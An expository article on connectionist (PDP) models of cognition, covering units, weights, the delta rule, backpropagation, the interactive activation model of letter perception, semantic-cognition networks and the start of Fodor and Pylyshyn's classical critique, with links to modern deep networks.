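# Connectionist Models in Cognitive Science and Their Continuity with Modern Deep Networks

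## How a connectionist network works and what theory it challenged

A connectionist model is a theory of a mental ability, such as reading a word aloud or recalling a face, expressed as a network of many simple units. The units are loosely patterned on nerve cells and joined by adjustable connections. The approach took its standard form in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986), which brought together several years of work by psychologists, computer scientists and neuroscientists. Connectionist models are also commonly called PDP models, after the book.

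Connectionism arose in opposition to an older view that thinking resembles a computer program applying rules to symbols. Defenders of that view replied that networks could not explain structured, rule-governed thought, especially language, and many researchers set the networks aside. The dispute has since reopened because the deep networks behind today's artificial intelligence descend from connectionist models. Even *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026), which sides with the critics, accepts that connectionist models of some form are the computational basis of large language models.

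### The symbolic account of mind

The computational theory of mind holds that the mind is itself a computing system. It played a central role in cognitive science during the 1960s and 1970s and was the orthodox view for many years (Rescorla, 2015, *The Computational Theory of Mind*). "Computing" had a fairly exact sense, which came from the mathematician Alan Turing. A Turing machine is an idealised device that reads, writes and erases symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. A finite table determines each step based only on the symbol in the current cell and the machine's current internal state, regardless of what the symbols mean.

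Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, turned this into a hypothesis about intelligence. They defined a "physical symbol system" as a set of symbols, which are physical patterns that combine into larger expressions, together with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. They proposed that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" means that any such system of adequate size can be organised to show general intelligence. They offered this as an empirical claim that could turn out false.

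In psychology the idea led to theories that look like short programs. Rogers and McClelland (2014), in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, give one for the English past tense. In outline:

```
GOAL: past tense of verb X
  1. fetch the speech sounds of X from memory
  2. attach the past-tense ending "d"
  3. adjust the ending to suit the last sound of X
```

With "walk", the second step yields "walk" plus "d", and the third changes the "d" to a "t" sound because "k" is voiceless. With "want", the third step inserts a vowel. The procedure works equally well for a newly coined verb, because it applies to anything labeled "verb". Later sections use "the classical theory" for the view that thinking is the manipulation of structured symbols by rules that respond to their structure. The theory's great attraction was that such rules don't depend on content, so a finite set of them covers an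 unlimited set of cases. For the same reason, they produce "goed" from "go", so the theory needs a separate memory for exceptions.

Rogers and McClelland list several assumptions that tended to come with theories of this kind, all of which connectionists came to reject. Mental processes were thought to be modular, meaning that each accepted one type of input, returned one type of output and ignored everything else. They were also thought to run in sequence. In Philip Gough's 1972 account of reading, one stage analyses the visual features of a word, a second converts the features into letters, and a third uses the finished string of letters to find the word. Learning was assumed to be all or nothing, since a rule is either in the system or absent from it. Much knowledge had to be innate, because too many possible sets of rules fit anything a child hears. The workings of the brain were considered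 largely irrelevant, much as a person can follow a program without knowing the electronics of the machine that runs it.

### Units, weights and activations

At any moment, each unit in a network has an activation, a number that often lies between 0 and 1. Units pass activation to one another through connections, each with a weight that determines how strongly the sender excites the receiver or, if the weight is negative, inhibits it. Input units take their activations from outside the network, and output units give its response. Hidden units lie between them and have no direct contact with the outside.

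A receiving unit first adds up what reaches it, multiplying each sender's activation by the weight of the connection. The total is its net input:

netᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ

Here aⱼ is the activation of sending unit j, wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit j to unit i, and Σⱼ means the sum over all sending units. An activation function F converts the net input into the unit's own activation, aᵢ = F(netᵢ). Thomas and McClelland describe the usual choices in *Connectionist Models of Cognition*. A threshold function switches the unit on only if the net input exceeds a set value. A linear function makes the activation proportional to the net input. The most common choice is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, like a softened threshold. Many models also give each unit a bias, a constant added to the net input that makes the unit easier or harder to turn on.

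All the units compute much the same simple function, so a network's abilities depend mainly on its weights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, supporters of the classical theory hold that the mind stores information in strings of symbols, like data in a computer's memory, while connectionists hold that it stores information in the strengths of connections. Rogers and McClelland explain that, on the connectionist view, remembering therefore means re-creating an earlier pattern of activation rather than retrieving a stored copy of the experience. The re-creation is imperfect and relies on weights that many other experiences have also shaped.

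A network becomes a theory of some mental ability only when a modeller decides what its inputs and outputs stand for. In a model of reading, the input might encode a word's spelling and the output its pronunciation. The modeller also chooses the layout of connections, the learning rule and the training examples, and these choices are also part of the theory. In some early models, the modeller set the weights by hand too. Rogers and McClelland treat a model's tens to thousands of units as approximating the states of far larger populations of real neurons, so a unit is not meant to represent a single neuron.

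### Learning by correcting errors

When a network has no hidden units, a simple rule can find its weights. The learner needs examples, each consisting of an input and the correct output, or target. The delta rule changes each weight according to the gap between target and output:

Δwᵢⱼ = η (tᵢ − aᵢ) aⱼ

Δwᵢⱼ is the change in the weight, tᵢ the target for the receiving unit, aᵢ its actual activation, and aⱼ the activation of the sender. The learning rate η (eta) is a small constant that controls the step size.

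Suppose a linear output unit has two inputs, with activations of 1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.2 and 0.4. Its output is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the target is 1, the error is 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.06, to 0.26, and the second by 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03, to 0.43. Given the same inputs again, the unit produces 0.26 + 0.215 = 0.475. Each step removes an eighth of the remaining error, so after ten steps in total the output is about 0.84.

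The second weight moved half as far because its input was half as active and so had contributed less to the shortfall. An input at zero would have left its weight unchanged. This procedure is an example of a general method called gradient descent. The error here is the square of the gap between target and output. Gradient descent calculates how much a tiny change in each weight would raise or lower the error, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it, with larger moves for weights that have a greater effect. For a single layer of linear units, a plot of the error against the weights is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, which small enough downhill steps will reach.

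### Why some problems need hidden units

A single layer of weights has a firm limit, which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. The standard example is "one or the other but not both", or exclusive-or. A unit with two inputs should turn on if exactly one of them is on, and stay off if neither or both are. The textbook chapter *Training Hidden Units with Back Propagation* sets out the four conditions that the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ would have to meet:

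- neither input on, output off: 0 < θ
- only the second on, output on: w₂ > θ
- only the first on, output on: w₁ > θ
- both on, output off: w₁ + w₂ < θ

The first condition makes θ positive. By the second and third, each weight alone exceeds θ, so their sum must exceed it too, and the fourth condition fails. No solution exists, so training cannot find one. Geometrically, the four input patterns are the corners of a square. A one-layer unit divides the square with a straight line, and no straight line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other.

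In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) explain why networks without hidden units fail at exclusive-or. Such networks tend to give similar outputs to external input patterns that overlap, but exclusive-or requires the same output for the patterns that overlap least. A hidden unit can change which patterns count as similar. In their hand-built solution, both inputs connect with weights of +1 to the output unit and to a hidden unit. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only when both inputs are on. It connects to the output unit with a weight of −2, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5.

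| Inputs | Net input to hidden unit | Hidden unit | Net input to output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

The hidden unit acts as a third input to the output unit and detects when both of the other inputs are on. With enough hidden units and the right connections, a network can produce any mapping from input patterns to output patterns.

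### Backpropagation

Those connections are hard to find because the delta rule needs a target for each receiving unit, and hidden units have none. Backpropagation solves this problem by calculating how much each hidden unit contributed to the errors at the output.

Backpropagation requires a smooth, nonlinear activation function. With a threshold function, a slight change in a weight usually has no effect on a unit's output and occasionally flips it. A linear function is smooth, but a chain of linear layers can compute nothing that a single linear layer cannot. Rumelhart and colleagues mostly used the logistic function, the sigmoid a = 1/(1 + e⁻ⁿᵉᵗ), whose slope at any point is a(1 − a).

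Training then alternates between two passes. In the forward pass, activation runs from input to output in the ordinary way. The backward pass starts at the output units, each of which receives an error signal δ (delta), the gap between target and activation times the slope of the activation function:

δₒ = (tₒ − aₒ) F′(netₒ)

A hidden unit's error signal comes from the units it feeds. Each of their signals travels back along the connection and is multiplied by its weight. The hidden unit sums the results and multiplies the total by its own slope:

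δₕ = F′(netₕ) Σₒ δₒ wₒₕ

If there are more hidden layers, the same calculation repeats for each one, moving backward. Each weight then changes by the product of the learning rate, the receiving unit's error signal and the sending unit's activation. This is the delta rule with a more general definition of error.

A small example shows how a hidden unit gets its error signal. Suppose a hidden unit with activation 0.5 inhibits an output unit through a weight of −2, and the output receives no other input. The output's net input is −1 and its activation is about 0.27. If the target is 1, the gap is 0.73 and the slope is about 0.20, so the output's error signal is their product, about 0.14. The hidden unit's slope is 0.25, so its signal is 0.25 × 0.14 × (−2), or about −0.07. The minus sign means that the hidden unit was too active, because it inhibited an output that should have been on. The weights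 that bring it activation will therefore fall, and its inhibitory weight to the output will move towards zero.

The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so the method remains practical as networks grow. But gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best solution once a network has hidden units. It can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small step increases the error although a better solution exists elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues ran exclusive-or hundreds of times and encountered this problem only twice. In one successful run, which took 558 sweeps through the four patterns, the network found a different solution from the hand-built one. Its hidden unit came on when *neither* input was on and switched the output off, while direct inhibitory connections switched the output off when both inputs were on. The experimenters had specified the task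 but not what the hidden unit would stand for. Connectionists have argued ever since over whether a brain could run anything like this procedure.

### Local and distributed representation

Another of their experiments showed how a network can represent items. Eight input units connected to eight output units through only three hidden units, and the network had to turn on the output that matched the active input. Each item had its own input unit, which is called local representation. There were too few hidden units to do the same, and training produced a code in which each item was a pattern across all three, such as (1, 1, 0) for the third item, (1, 1, 1) for the fourth and (0.5, 0, 0) for the first. In a distributed representation like this, a pattern over many units stands for one item, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many items.

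Local representation is easier to read and to build than distributed representation. The main argument for distributed representation is that it helps a network generalise. A chapter in Rumelhart and McClelland's book, with Geoffrey Hinton as first author, illustrates this with an example. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it a little more likely that gorillas do too. If each animal has its own unit, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections doesn't affect the gorilla unit, so the modeller must add another process to generalise between them. No such process is needed if the two animals are represented by overlapping patterns of activity, because changing the connections of the units they share also changes the network's response to gorillas.

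The delta rule is enough to make a network generalize from one species to another. In a simple example, one input unit is active for every ape, and each species also has a unit of its own. All these units connect, with weights starting at zero, to an output that means "likes onions". One round of training on chimpanzees, with a target of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, raises the weights of the shared unit and the chimpanzee unit to 0.5 each. The output is then 1 for chimpanzees and 0.5 for gorillas, although the network has not been trained on gorillas. A round of training on gibbons, with a target of 0, lowers the shared weight to 0.25, which reduces the output to 0.25 for gorillas and 0.75 for chimpanzees. The drop for chimpanzees shows that new learning can damage old learning. Further training on both chimpanzees and gibbons brings the output to 1 for chimpanzees, 0 for gibbons and about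 a third for gorillas.

The same chapter acknowledges two drawbacks of distributed representation. When items are unrelated, what the network learns about one spreads to the others and interferes with them. And if "chimpanzee" and "onion" are alternative patterns over the same units, the network cannot easily represent both at once, let alone record which one does the eating. The chapter's solution to this second problem is a separate group of units for each role, one for the agent and one for the thing acted on. Critics of connectionism later emphasized this problem.

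### Deep networks, language models and transformers

A deep network has the same ingredients but many more layers of hidden units. Networks of the 1980s typically had three layers, including input and output. Thomas and McClelland write that recent ones have tens or even hundreds, and are usually trained by backpropagation on large collections of data. A language model is a network that has learned to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in text. Most current language models are transformers, in which the processing at each position in the text draws on earlier positions through attention, a learned mechanism that determines, for each input, how much each earlier position contributes. Older language networks had to compress all the preceding text into a single pattern of activation. *Looking forward* (2025) observes that large language models write fluently without relying overtly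 on any of the symbolic representations that linguistic theory is based on. *The New Associationism* (2026) cautions that these successes belong to many-layered networks trained with backpropagation, typically in particular designs such as the transformer, and not to neural networks in general.

### Marr's three levels

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that a network competes with a theory like the past-tense program, on the grounds that the program describes the mind and the network describes the machinery. Both sides have argued this point using a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982), between three levels at which to understand any device that processes information.

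Marr's example was a supermarket cash register. The computational level specifies what the device does and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because shoppers expect, for instance, that the order of the goods will not affect the bill. The second level, representation and algorithm, specifies how the register adds. It might use Arabic numerals and add the rightmost digits first, carrying when a sum exceeds nine. The third level is the physical implementation. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as a register built from transistors. Marr held that the levels are only loosely coupled, and gave the first some priority.

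The psychologist Donald Broadbent used the scheme against the connectionists. He argued that whether memory is distributed is a matter of implementation, so psychological evidence has no bearing on it. Rumelhart and McClelland answered that their models belong at the middle level, as do most psychological theories. Psychologists measure speed, patterns of error and the effects of noise, which all depend on how a task is done. Marr's own work supports this answer. Perceptual experiments convinced him that the brain did not use his first algorithm for combining the images from the two eyes. The experiments favoured his second algorithm, although both had the same computational theory.

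Connectionists also argued that the hardware matters. Neurons are slow, so an algorithm that needs more than about one sequential step per millisecond is a poor candidate for the brain, even if it computes the right answer. Marr would have agreed in part, since he noted that some types of algorithm suit some physical materials better than others.

A subtler version of the objection compares symbolic theories to programs in a high-level language and networks to the machine code underneath. If both describe the same process, the simpler description seems preferable. Rumelhart and McClelland replied that the two match exactly only when somebody wrote the high-level program first and compiled it into machine code, and nobody programmed the brain that way. They preferred a comparison with physics, in which Newton's mechanics closely approximates quantum theory over a wide range but fails outside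 it. Similarly, they saw rules and symbols as useful summaries of what a network does, accurate in many cases but not all. Although the analogy does not show that the mind works this way, it suggests that experimenters look for behaviour that closely follows a rule but departs from it in ways that a network would predict and the rule would not.

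## The connectionist position: perception and knowledge without stored rules

Connectionists hold that a mind can behave as if it followed rules without containing any. Rogers and McClelland illustrate the idea with a honeycomb. On their account, bees pack together and secrete wax, and pressure from all sides moulds it into regular hexagons, though an observer might suppose that every bee knows a rule for building them. Connectionists likewise regard rules of spelling and grammar as rough descriptions of a network's behaviour. Flusberg and McClelland (2014), in *Connectionism and the Emergence of Mind*, take the same view of schemas and analogies. They add that no single weight stands for a fact, since many different associations pass through each one.

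Much of the early evidence concerned context. Flusberg and McClelland show the words THE CAT with the middle letter of each drawn in the same shape, yet readers see an H in the first word and an A in the second. Meaning affects grammatical interpretation in a similar way. In "The birdwatcher saw the bird with binoculars", most people take the binoculars to be the means of seeing. In "The bird saw the birdwatcher with binoculars", they take the binoculars to belong to the birdwatcher, although the grammatical categories come in the same order. Such effects are hard to explain with a model like Gough's, in which the reader finishes identifying the letters before looking for the word. Connectionists proposed that many pieces of evidence influence the interpretation at once, until the network settles on one that fits them well overall, a process they call constraint satisfaction.

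Rogers and McClelland set out seven principles of parallel distributed processing. Four cover the basics of any such network: spreading activation, distributed representation, knowledge held in the weights, and learning by changing them. Under the other three, influence generally runs in both directions between groups of units; processing, learning and representation are all graded and subject to random variation; and what a network learns depends on the statistics of its environment, such as which things occur together and how often. Some connectionists reject one or another of these principles, and most models leave some out for simplicity, which in one case later caused a long dispute.

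### How words help people see letters

Psychologists had known since the nineteenth century that people identify letters more accurately in words than in random strings. An experiment by Gerald Reicher in 1969 ruled out the explanation that people were guessing the rest of a word from the parts they had seen, such as WOR and part of another letter. Reicher briefly showed a word, an unpronounceable string or a single letter, followed it with a patterned mask, and asked which of two letters had appeared in a given position. After WORK, the choice might be between K and D. Both letters complete a word, so knowing English does not favour either. People still identified letters more accurately in words than in nonwords or alone. The advantage over single letters also makes forgetting an unlikely explanation, because one letter is easier to remember than four.

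McClelland and Rumelhart (1981), in *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception*, explained this word-superiority effect with a three-level network. At the lowest level, units detect the presence or absence of 14 line segments in each of four letter positions. The next level has a unit for every letter in every position, and the top level has a unit for each of 1,179 four-letter English words.

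Each unit excites the units it is consistent with at the level above and inhibits the others. An initial T, for example, excites TAKE and TIME and inhibits WORK. Words inhibit one another, because only one can occupy a given place, and active words send excitation back down to their letters. This is a network with local representation and no learning. McClelland and Rumelhart set the weights by hand and made them the same for every word:

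| Connection | Strength |
|---|---|
| Feature to letter, excitation | 0.005 |
| Feature to letter, inhibition | 0.15 |
| Letter to word, excitation | 0.07 |
| Letter to word, inhibition | 0.04 |
| Word to word, inhibition | 0.21 |
| Word to letter, excitation | 0.30 |

Activations range from −0.2 to 1, and only units with positive activation influence others. On each time step, a unit with a positive net input changes by

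Δa = net × (1 − a) − 0.07(a − r)

where r is the unit's resting level. The factor (1 − a) stops the activation from passing 1, and the last term pulls it back towards rest. If the net input is negative, (a + 0.2) replaces (1 − a), which stops the activation from falling below −0.2. Letters rest at zero and words slightly below it, with common words highest. The model's answers depend on a running average of the letter activations, so a brief burst of activity may not be enough for a correct report. The mask supplies new features, which quickly drive the old letters down.

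The model closely matched the results of a 1973 experiment in which people saw bright letters followed by a patterned mask. People chose the correct letter 80% of the time when it appeared in a word and 65% when it was surrounded by number signs, while the model scored 81% and 66%. The match was worse for dim displays with a blank mask. People scored 78% and 73%, while the model scored 78% and 68%, so its advantage for words was twice as large as theirs. McClelland and Rumelhart suggested that people sometimes retain a visual impression of the letter, which would reduce the benefit of seeing it in a word.

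### From SPET to SPCT

The advantage extends to strings that are not words but could be. People identify the P more accurately in SPET than in XPQJ. An obvious explanation is that readers know the rules of English spelling, which SPET obeys. The model contains no such rules, yet it produces the same advantage. With the weights above, it works as follows:

1. The features of S, P, E and T excite the matching letter units. P fits all 14 features in its position and receives 14 × 0.005 = 0.07. A letter that conflicts with even one feature receives at most 13 × 0.005 − 0.15 = −0.085, so it stays inactive.
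2. The active letters excite some words and inhibit others. SPAT, SPIT and SPOT each match three letters and conflict with one. If the four letters are equally active, each of these words receives 3 × 0.07 − 0.04 = 0.17 times the letters' activation. A word that matches two letters receives only 0.06 times that activation, and a word that matches one is inhibited.
3. SPAT, SPIT and SPOT become active and inhibit one another, which keeps each of them weaker than a word that was actually on display.
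4. All three send excitation back to S, P and T. If each word has reached an activation of 0.1, the P unit gains 3 × 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is more than its features supply. The words also excite A, I and O in the third position, but the visual features hold those letters down.
5. When the mask arrives, the P unit is more active than it would have been without the words, so the model is more likely to report it.

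In XPQJ, no word matches enough letters to become active, and P has to rely on its features alone.

These steps don't depend on whether the string is pronounceable. In SPCT, the C conflicts with SPAT, SPIT and SPOT exactly as the E did in SPET, so the three words receive the same input and P should benefit just as much. Rumelhart and McClelland (1982) tested this surprising prediction in *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception*. They prepared twenty sets of strings, each using the same two alternative letters in all three types of context. In one set, people had to tell P from L in SPCT or SLCT, in SPET or SLET, and among the letters X, Q and J.

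| Type of string | People correct | Model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Consonants resembling words (SPCT) | 78% | 79% |
| Pronounceable (SPET) | 78% | 79% |
| Consonants unlike words (XPQJ) | 62% | 68% |

SPET did not beat SPCT, which is hard to explain with spelling rules even if regularity comes in degrees. SPCT may be more regular than XPQJ, but SPET is more regular than SPCT and so should have beaten it. The experiment could have missed a small difference, since the 95% confidence interval extended 4.6 percentage points either way. Kathryn Spoehr and Edward Smith had earlier found an advantage for pronounceable strings, although they had not chosen their consonant strings to resemble as many words as possible.

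In other experiments, as Rumelhart and McClelland lengthened the display of the surrounding letters relative to the target, accuracy rose from below 65% to above 80%. In the simulation, it rose from 66% to 81%. Surrounding the target with numerals instead of letters removed the benefit, so the early letters were not merely a warning that something was about to appear.

The model fitted some results less easily. Thomas Carr and colleagues found in 1978 that strings like SPET help only when people expect to see such strings, whereas real words help regardless. Rumelhart and McClelland suggested that people who don't expect them raise the inhibition from letters to words to 0.21. A word that matches three letters then receives 3 × 0.07 − 0.21 = 0 and stays inactive. This accounts for the result, but they proposed it afterwards, and it adds an adjustable parameter to the model. Masks made of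 letters were harder to explain. They sharply reduce the advantage of words, which the standard model did not predict, and the settings that reproduced this effect no longer fitted the timing experiments. The SPCT result is stronger evidence than any of these fits because the model predicted it before it was observed.

Thomas and McClelland point out that modern deep networks for recognising objects learn levels of increasing abstraction, whereas the 1981 model had them built in.

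### Massaro's objection and the missing noise

In 1989 the psychologist Dominic Massaro challenged the two-way flow of activation in TRACE, a model of speech perception that McClelland and Jeffrey Elman had built on the same principles as the letter model. In Massaro's experiment, people heard sounds ranging in five steps from "l" to "r" and reported which of the two they heard. The preceding consonant supplied the context, since English has words beginning with "sli" but not "sri", and with "tri" but not "tli", while "pli" and "pri" both occur.

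People's answers in many experiments of this kind follow a simple equation:

ln(pᵣ / pₗ) = S + C

Here pᵣ and pₗ are the probabilities of answering "r" and "l", S depends only on the sound, and C only on the context. If the sound is perfectly ambiguous, S is 0, and a context with C = 1 raises the probability of "r" from 50% to 73%. If the sound already favours "r" with S = 2, the same context raises it from 88% to 95%. Context changes the probability most when the sound is least clear, even though C stays the same. TRACE did not follow this pattern, and Massaro suspected that feedback from words to sounds was distorting the evidence, which would have ruled out every model with such feedback.

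McClelland (1991), in *Stochastic Interactive Processes and the Effect of Context on Perception*, traced the failure instead to the models' lack of randomness. TRACE and the letter model always responded to a given input with the same activations, which a separate formula then turned into probabilities. In a more realistic version, either the input or the processing varies at random, so the network settles on "r" on some trials and "l" on others, and the probability of each outcome is how often it occurs. With that change, interactive models could reproduce the equation. McClelland showed this for the original kind of network by simulation, and only under certain conditions. For a variant based on the Boltzmann machine, a network whose units switch on and off at random with probabilities that depend on their inputs, a mathematical proof covered a wide range of conditions.

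McClelland, Mirman and colleagues (2014), in *Interactive Activation and Mutual Constraint Satisfaction in Perception and Cognition*, concede that the early models departed from human data and from the best use of the evidence. But they note that the distortion appeared even when a model combined two sources of bottom-up evidence without feedback. Massaro had therefore found a real fault, but feedback did not cause it. McClelland and colleagues also describe a later version of the letter model that keeps the two-way flow and follows the laws of probability. This version shows that feedback is compatible with the data, but it does not show that people use feedback, because quite different processes could lead to the same equation, as McClelland observed in 1991. Dennis Norris and other researchers continued to argue against feedback in speech perception.

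### Learning what things are

The letter model depends on units and weights that its designers supplied. Connectionists also needed to show that a network could learn organised knowledge, and general knowledge about living things became an important test.

In the older account, which Ross Quillian proposed in the 1960s, the mind stores facts in a hierarchy. McClelland and Rogers explain in *The Parallel Distributed Processing Approach to Semantic Cognition* that, in this account, a person deciding whether a canary can breathe looks under "canary" and, if the fact isn't there, moves up to "bird" and then to "animal". The scheme saves space, because a fact about all animals needs storing only once. It also generalises immediately, since anything filed under "bird" inherits everything true of birds.

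Around 1990 Rumelhart designed a network that learns the same kind of facts without a hierarchy. Rogers and McClelland's *Semantic Cognition* (2003) developed it into a theory of how people acquire, use and lose knowledge. The basic version covers two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish. Its input is an item and one of four relations, "is a", "is", "can" or "has". Its output is every word or phrase that correctly completes the statement. Given "canary" and "can", for example, it should turn on "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing".

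Each item has its own input unit, so a canary's input is no more like a robin's than like an oak's. The item units feed a small hidden layer, where each item develops its own distributed representation. This layer and the relation units feed a second hidden layer, which feeds the output layer. Backpropagation adjusts all the weights.

At first the small random weights give all eight items nearly the same representation. Training separates the plants from the animals, then the birds from the fish and the trees from the flowers, and finally the individual species. The representations of the robin and the canary stay similar for a long time because the two birds share most of their properties, so their errors change the weights in similar ways. Properties that occur together, such as wings, feathers and flight, have the greatest effect because they all change the weights in the same direction.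 The psychologists Frank Keil and Jean Mandler reported a similar order in children, with broad distinctions, such as animals versus other things, coming before finer ones.

Many developmental psychologists had argued that some of children's early knowledge must be innate, because children treat a property as important for one kind of thing and unimportant for another, which seems to require knowing the kinds in advance. Rogers and McClelland reply that a general learning rule can discover the kinds and their important properties together. Rumelhart's network learns that things with the same everyday name tend to share parts but not necessarily colours, although nobody built in that distinction. Rogers and McClelland also argue that infants' earliest knowledge tends to concern regularities that hold almost everywhere, such as unsupported objects falling, which a general learner would pick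 up first. Their argument removes one reason for assuming innate knowledge, but it does not show that infants have none.

Rogers and McClelland also used the model to explain semantic dementia, a disease in which people gradually lose their knowledge of what words mean and what objects are, usually starting with details. John Hodges and colleagues tested one patient over about eighteen months. The patient first named a picture of a swan correctly, later called it a bird, and finally an animal. To imitate the disease, Rogers and McClelland added random noise that disturbed the network's representations of the items. The network lost specific facts, such as that a canary can sing, before general ones, such as that it can move.

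A damaged network loses details first because of the distances between its representations. The canary's pattern is close to the robin's, so a small disturbance can turn one into the other, and "can sing" is true only of patterns close to the canary's. "Can move" is true across the much larger region that contains all the animals, so a damaged pattern usually still falls inside it. A stored hierarchy can also lose its details first, but only if its designer adds an assumption about which links fail, whereas in the network this order follows from how it learned.

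Its main weakness is that the modeller chooses the properties. If a network receives "has wings" and "can fly" as ready-made units, the modeller has already solved much of the problem. In *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition*, Jain, Lake and Gureckis describe a well-known limitation of this kind and adapt the model to work from raw image pixels.

### Why learning comes in stages

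For years the evidence that networks learn broad categories first came from simulations, which could not show why this happens or how general it is. In 2013 Andrew Saxe, McClelland and Surya Ganguli explained it mathematically in *Learning Hierarchical Category Structure in Deep Neural Networks*. They studied networks with linear units and one hidden layer. The hidden layer adds no computing power in such networks, but it changes how they learn, and the learning is simple enough to solve exactly.

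Their method uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to break a table of items and properties into independent patterns. Each pattern pairs a contrast among the items, such as animals versus plants, with the properties that go with it. A pattern's strength, s, measures how much of the table it accounts for.

Take one pattern on its own. It enters the hidden layer through a weight w₁ and leaves through a weight w₂, so the network has learned it to the extent a = w₁w₂. Training should bring a up to s. Gradient descent changes w₁ at the rate w₂(s − a)/τ and w₂ at the rate w₁(s − a)/τ, where the constant τ (tau) sets the overall pace. If the two weights start out equal, it follows that

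da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

The factor a explains the stages. While a is close to zero, each weight is too small to pass much of an error signal to the other, so almost nothing happens. As a grows, learning speeds up, and it slows again as a approaches s. The solution is an S-shaped curve that starts from a small initial value a₀:

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Because s multiplies time in the exponent, the network learns strong patterns earlier and faster than weak ones. Without a hidden layer, the equation is da/dt = (s − a)/τ. Every pattern closes the same fraction of the remaining gap between a and s in a given time, and learning does not happen in stages.

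A small example shows how this produces categories. Suppose there are four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All of them grow. The two animals move and the two plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: wings for the canary, gills for the salmon, bark for the oak and petals for the rose. With a₀ = 0.01, the formula gives these times:

| Pattern | Strength s | Time until half learned |
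|---|---|---|
| What all four have in common | 2.65 | 1.05τ |
| Animals versus plants | 1.73 | 1.49τ |
| Canary versus salmon, and oak versus rose | 1.00 | 2.30τ |

The network also makes a temporary mistake. When it has mostly learned to separate animals from plants but not yet the canary from the salmon, it tends to give each animal the average properties of both. Its output for "gills", given the canary, climbs to about 0.3 and then falls back to zero, although no training example linked canaries with gills. Partway through training, the larger semantic model similarly attributes leaves to pines. Psychologists have often taken such errors in children as a sign that the child has just found a rule and is applying it too widely, but in these networks the errors arise while every weight changes smoothly.

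The exact solution depends on linear units, small starting weights and inputs that do not overlap, so it applies only approximately to Rumelhart's network. It shows that sudden progress between long plateaus is not, on its own, evidence that a learner has discovered a rule. It does not show how children learn, since a quite different learner might also pick up the strongest patterns first.

### What psychology gained

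Before these models, a theory in cognitive psychology was often a diagram of boxes with a verbal description of what each box did. A working network has to produce a response to every item, which exposes gaps that a description can hide. It can also produce predictions that its designers would not have reached by intuition. The idea that knowledge of words helps perception was old, but the prediction that SPCT would be as easy to perceive as SPET came from the details of excitation and inhibition.

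Simulated damage changed how psychologists interpreted brain injuries. Some patients lose knowledge of animals but keep most of their knowledge of tools, while others show the reverse. Researchers had commonly taken such a pair of cases as proof that the brain stores the two kinds of knowledge separately. According to Rogers and McClelland, a 1991 model by Martha Farah and McClelland produced both patterns without separate stores. Some of its units represented what things look like, and others represented what they are for. Animals relied more on the visual units and tools more on the functional ones, so damage to the visual connections harmed knowledge of animals more. It even impaired functional facts about animals, because too little of each animal's pattern survived to support the rest. The model showed that such a pair of cases does not prove that separate stores exist, though they remain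 possible.

Researchers applied the same principles well beyond letters and animals. They adapted the interactive activation model to face recognition and to bilingual readers, whose two languages share one system. Networks that learn from examples produced the past tense of verbs and read words aloud. Elman's networks predicted the next word in a sentence, and others modeled memory and its failures. Symbolic accounts had usually used separate rules for each of these abilities.

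These models draw on a common set of principles, but no single network embodies all of them. The letter model has feedback between levels but no learning and, in its original form, no random variation. Rumelhart's semantic network learns, but activation flows through it in only one direction. Rogers and McClelland defend such simplifications by comparing models with maps, which are useful because they leave things out. They accept that this makes it hard to tell whether a model fails because of its principles or its simplifications, and they consider it an open question whether one integrated model could account for everything the separate ones do.

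## The classical position: thought as operations on structured symbols

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that no connectionist model could be a theory of how people think. Critics of neural networks still start from their paper.

They agreed with connectionists that the mind contains representations, and they accepted that the brain might well be a network. They also denied that classical theorists must find a stored rule behind every regularity in behaviour. An engineer can wire a program into a computer, which then follows rules that it does not store. So a mind that follows rules without storing them, as bees do when they build honeycomb, is not evidence against the classical theory. The theory does require the representations on which the machine operates to have structure.

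### Symbols with parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn define the classical theory by two claims. The first is that mental representations combine into larger ones, whose meaning depends on what the parts mean and how they are arranged. The second is that mental processes respond to that arrangement. Fodor called such a system of representations the "language of thought".

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". Whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on the classical machine's tape, the machine writes P. The expression "A and B" literally contains the expression "A", and the same operation works on expressions of any length. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A and B" that excites a node labelled "A". These labels are only for the reader. Swapping them would not change how the network runs, but changing the symbols on the tape would change what the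 classical machine does.

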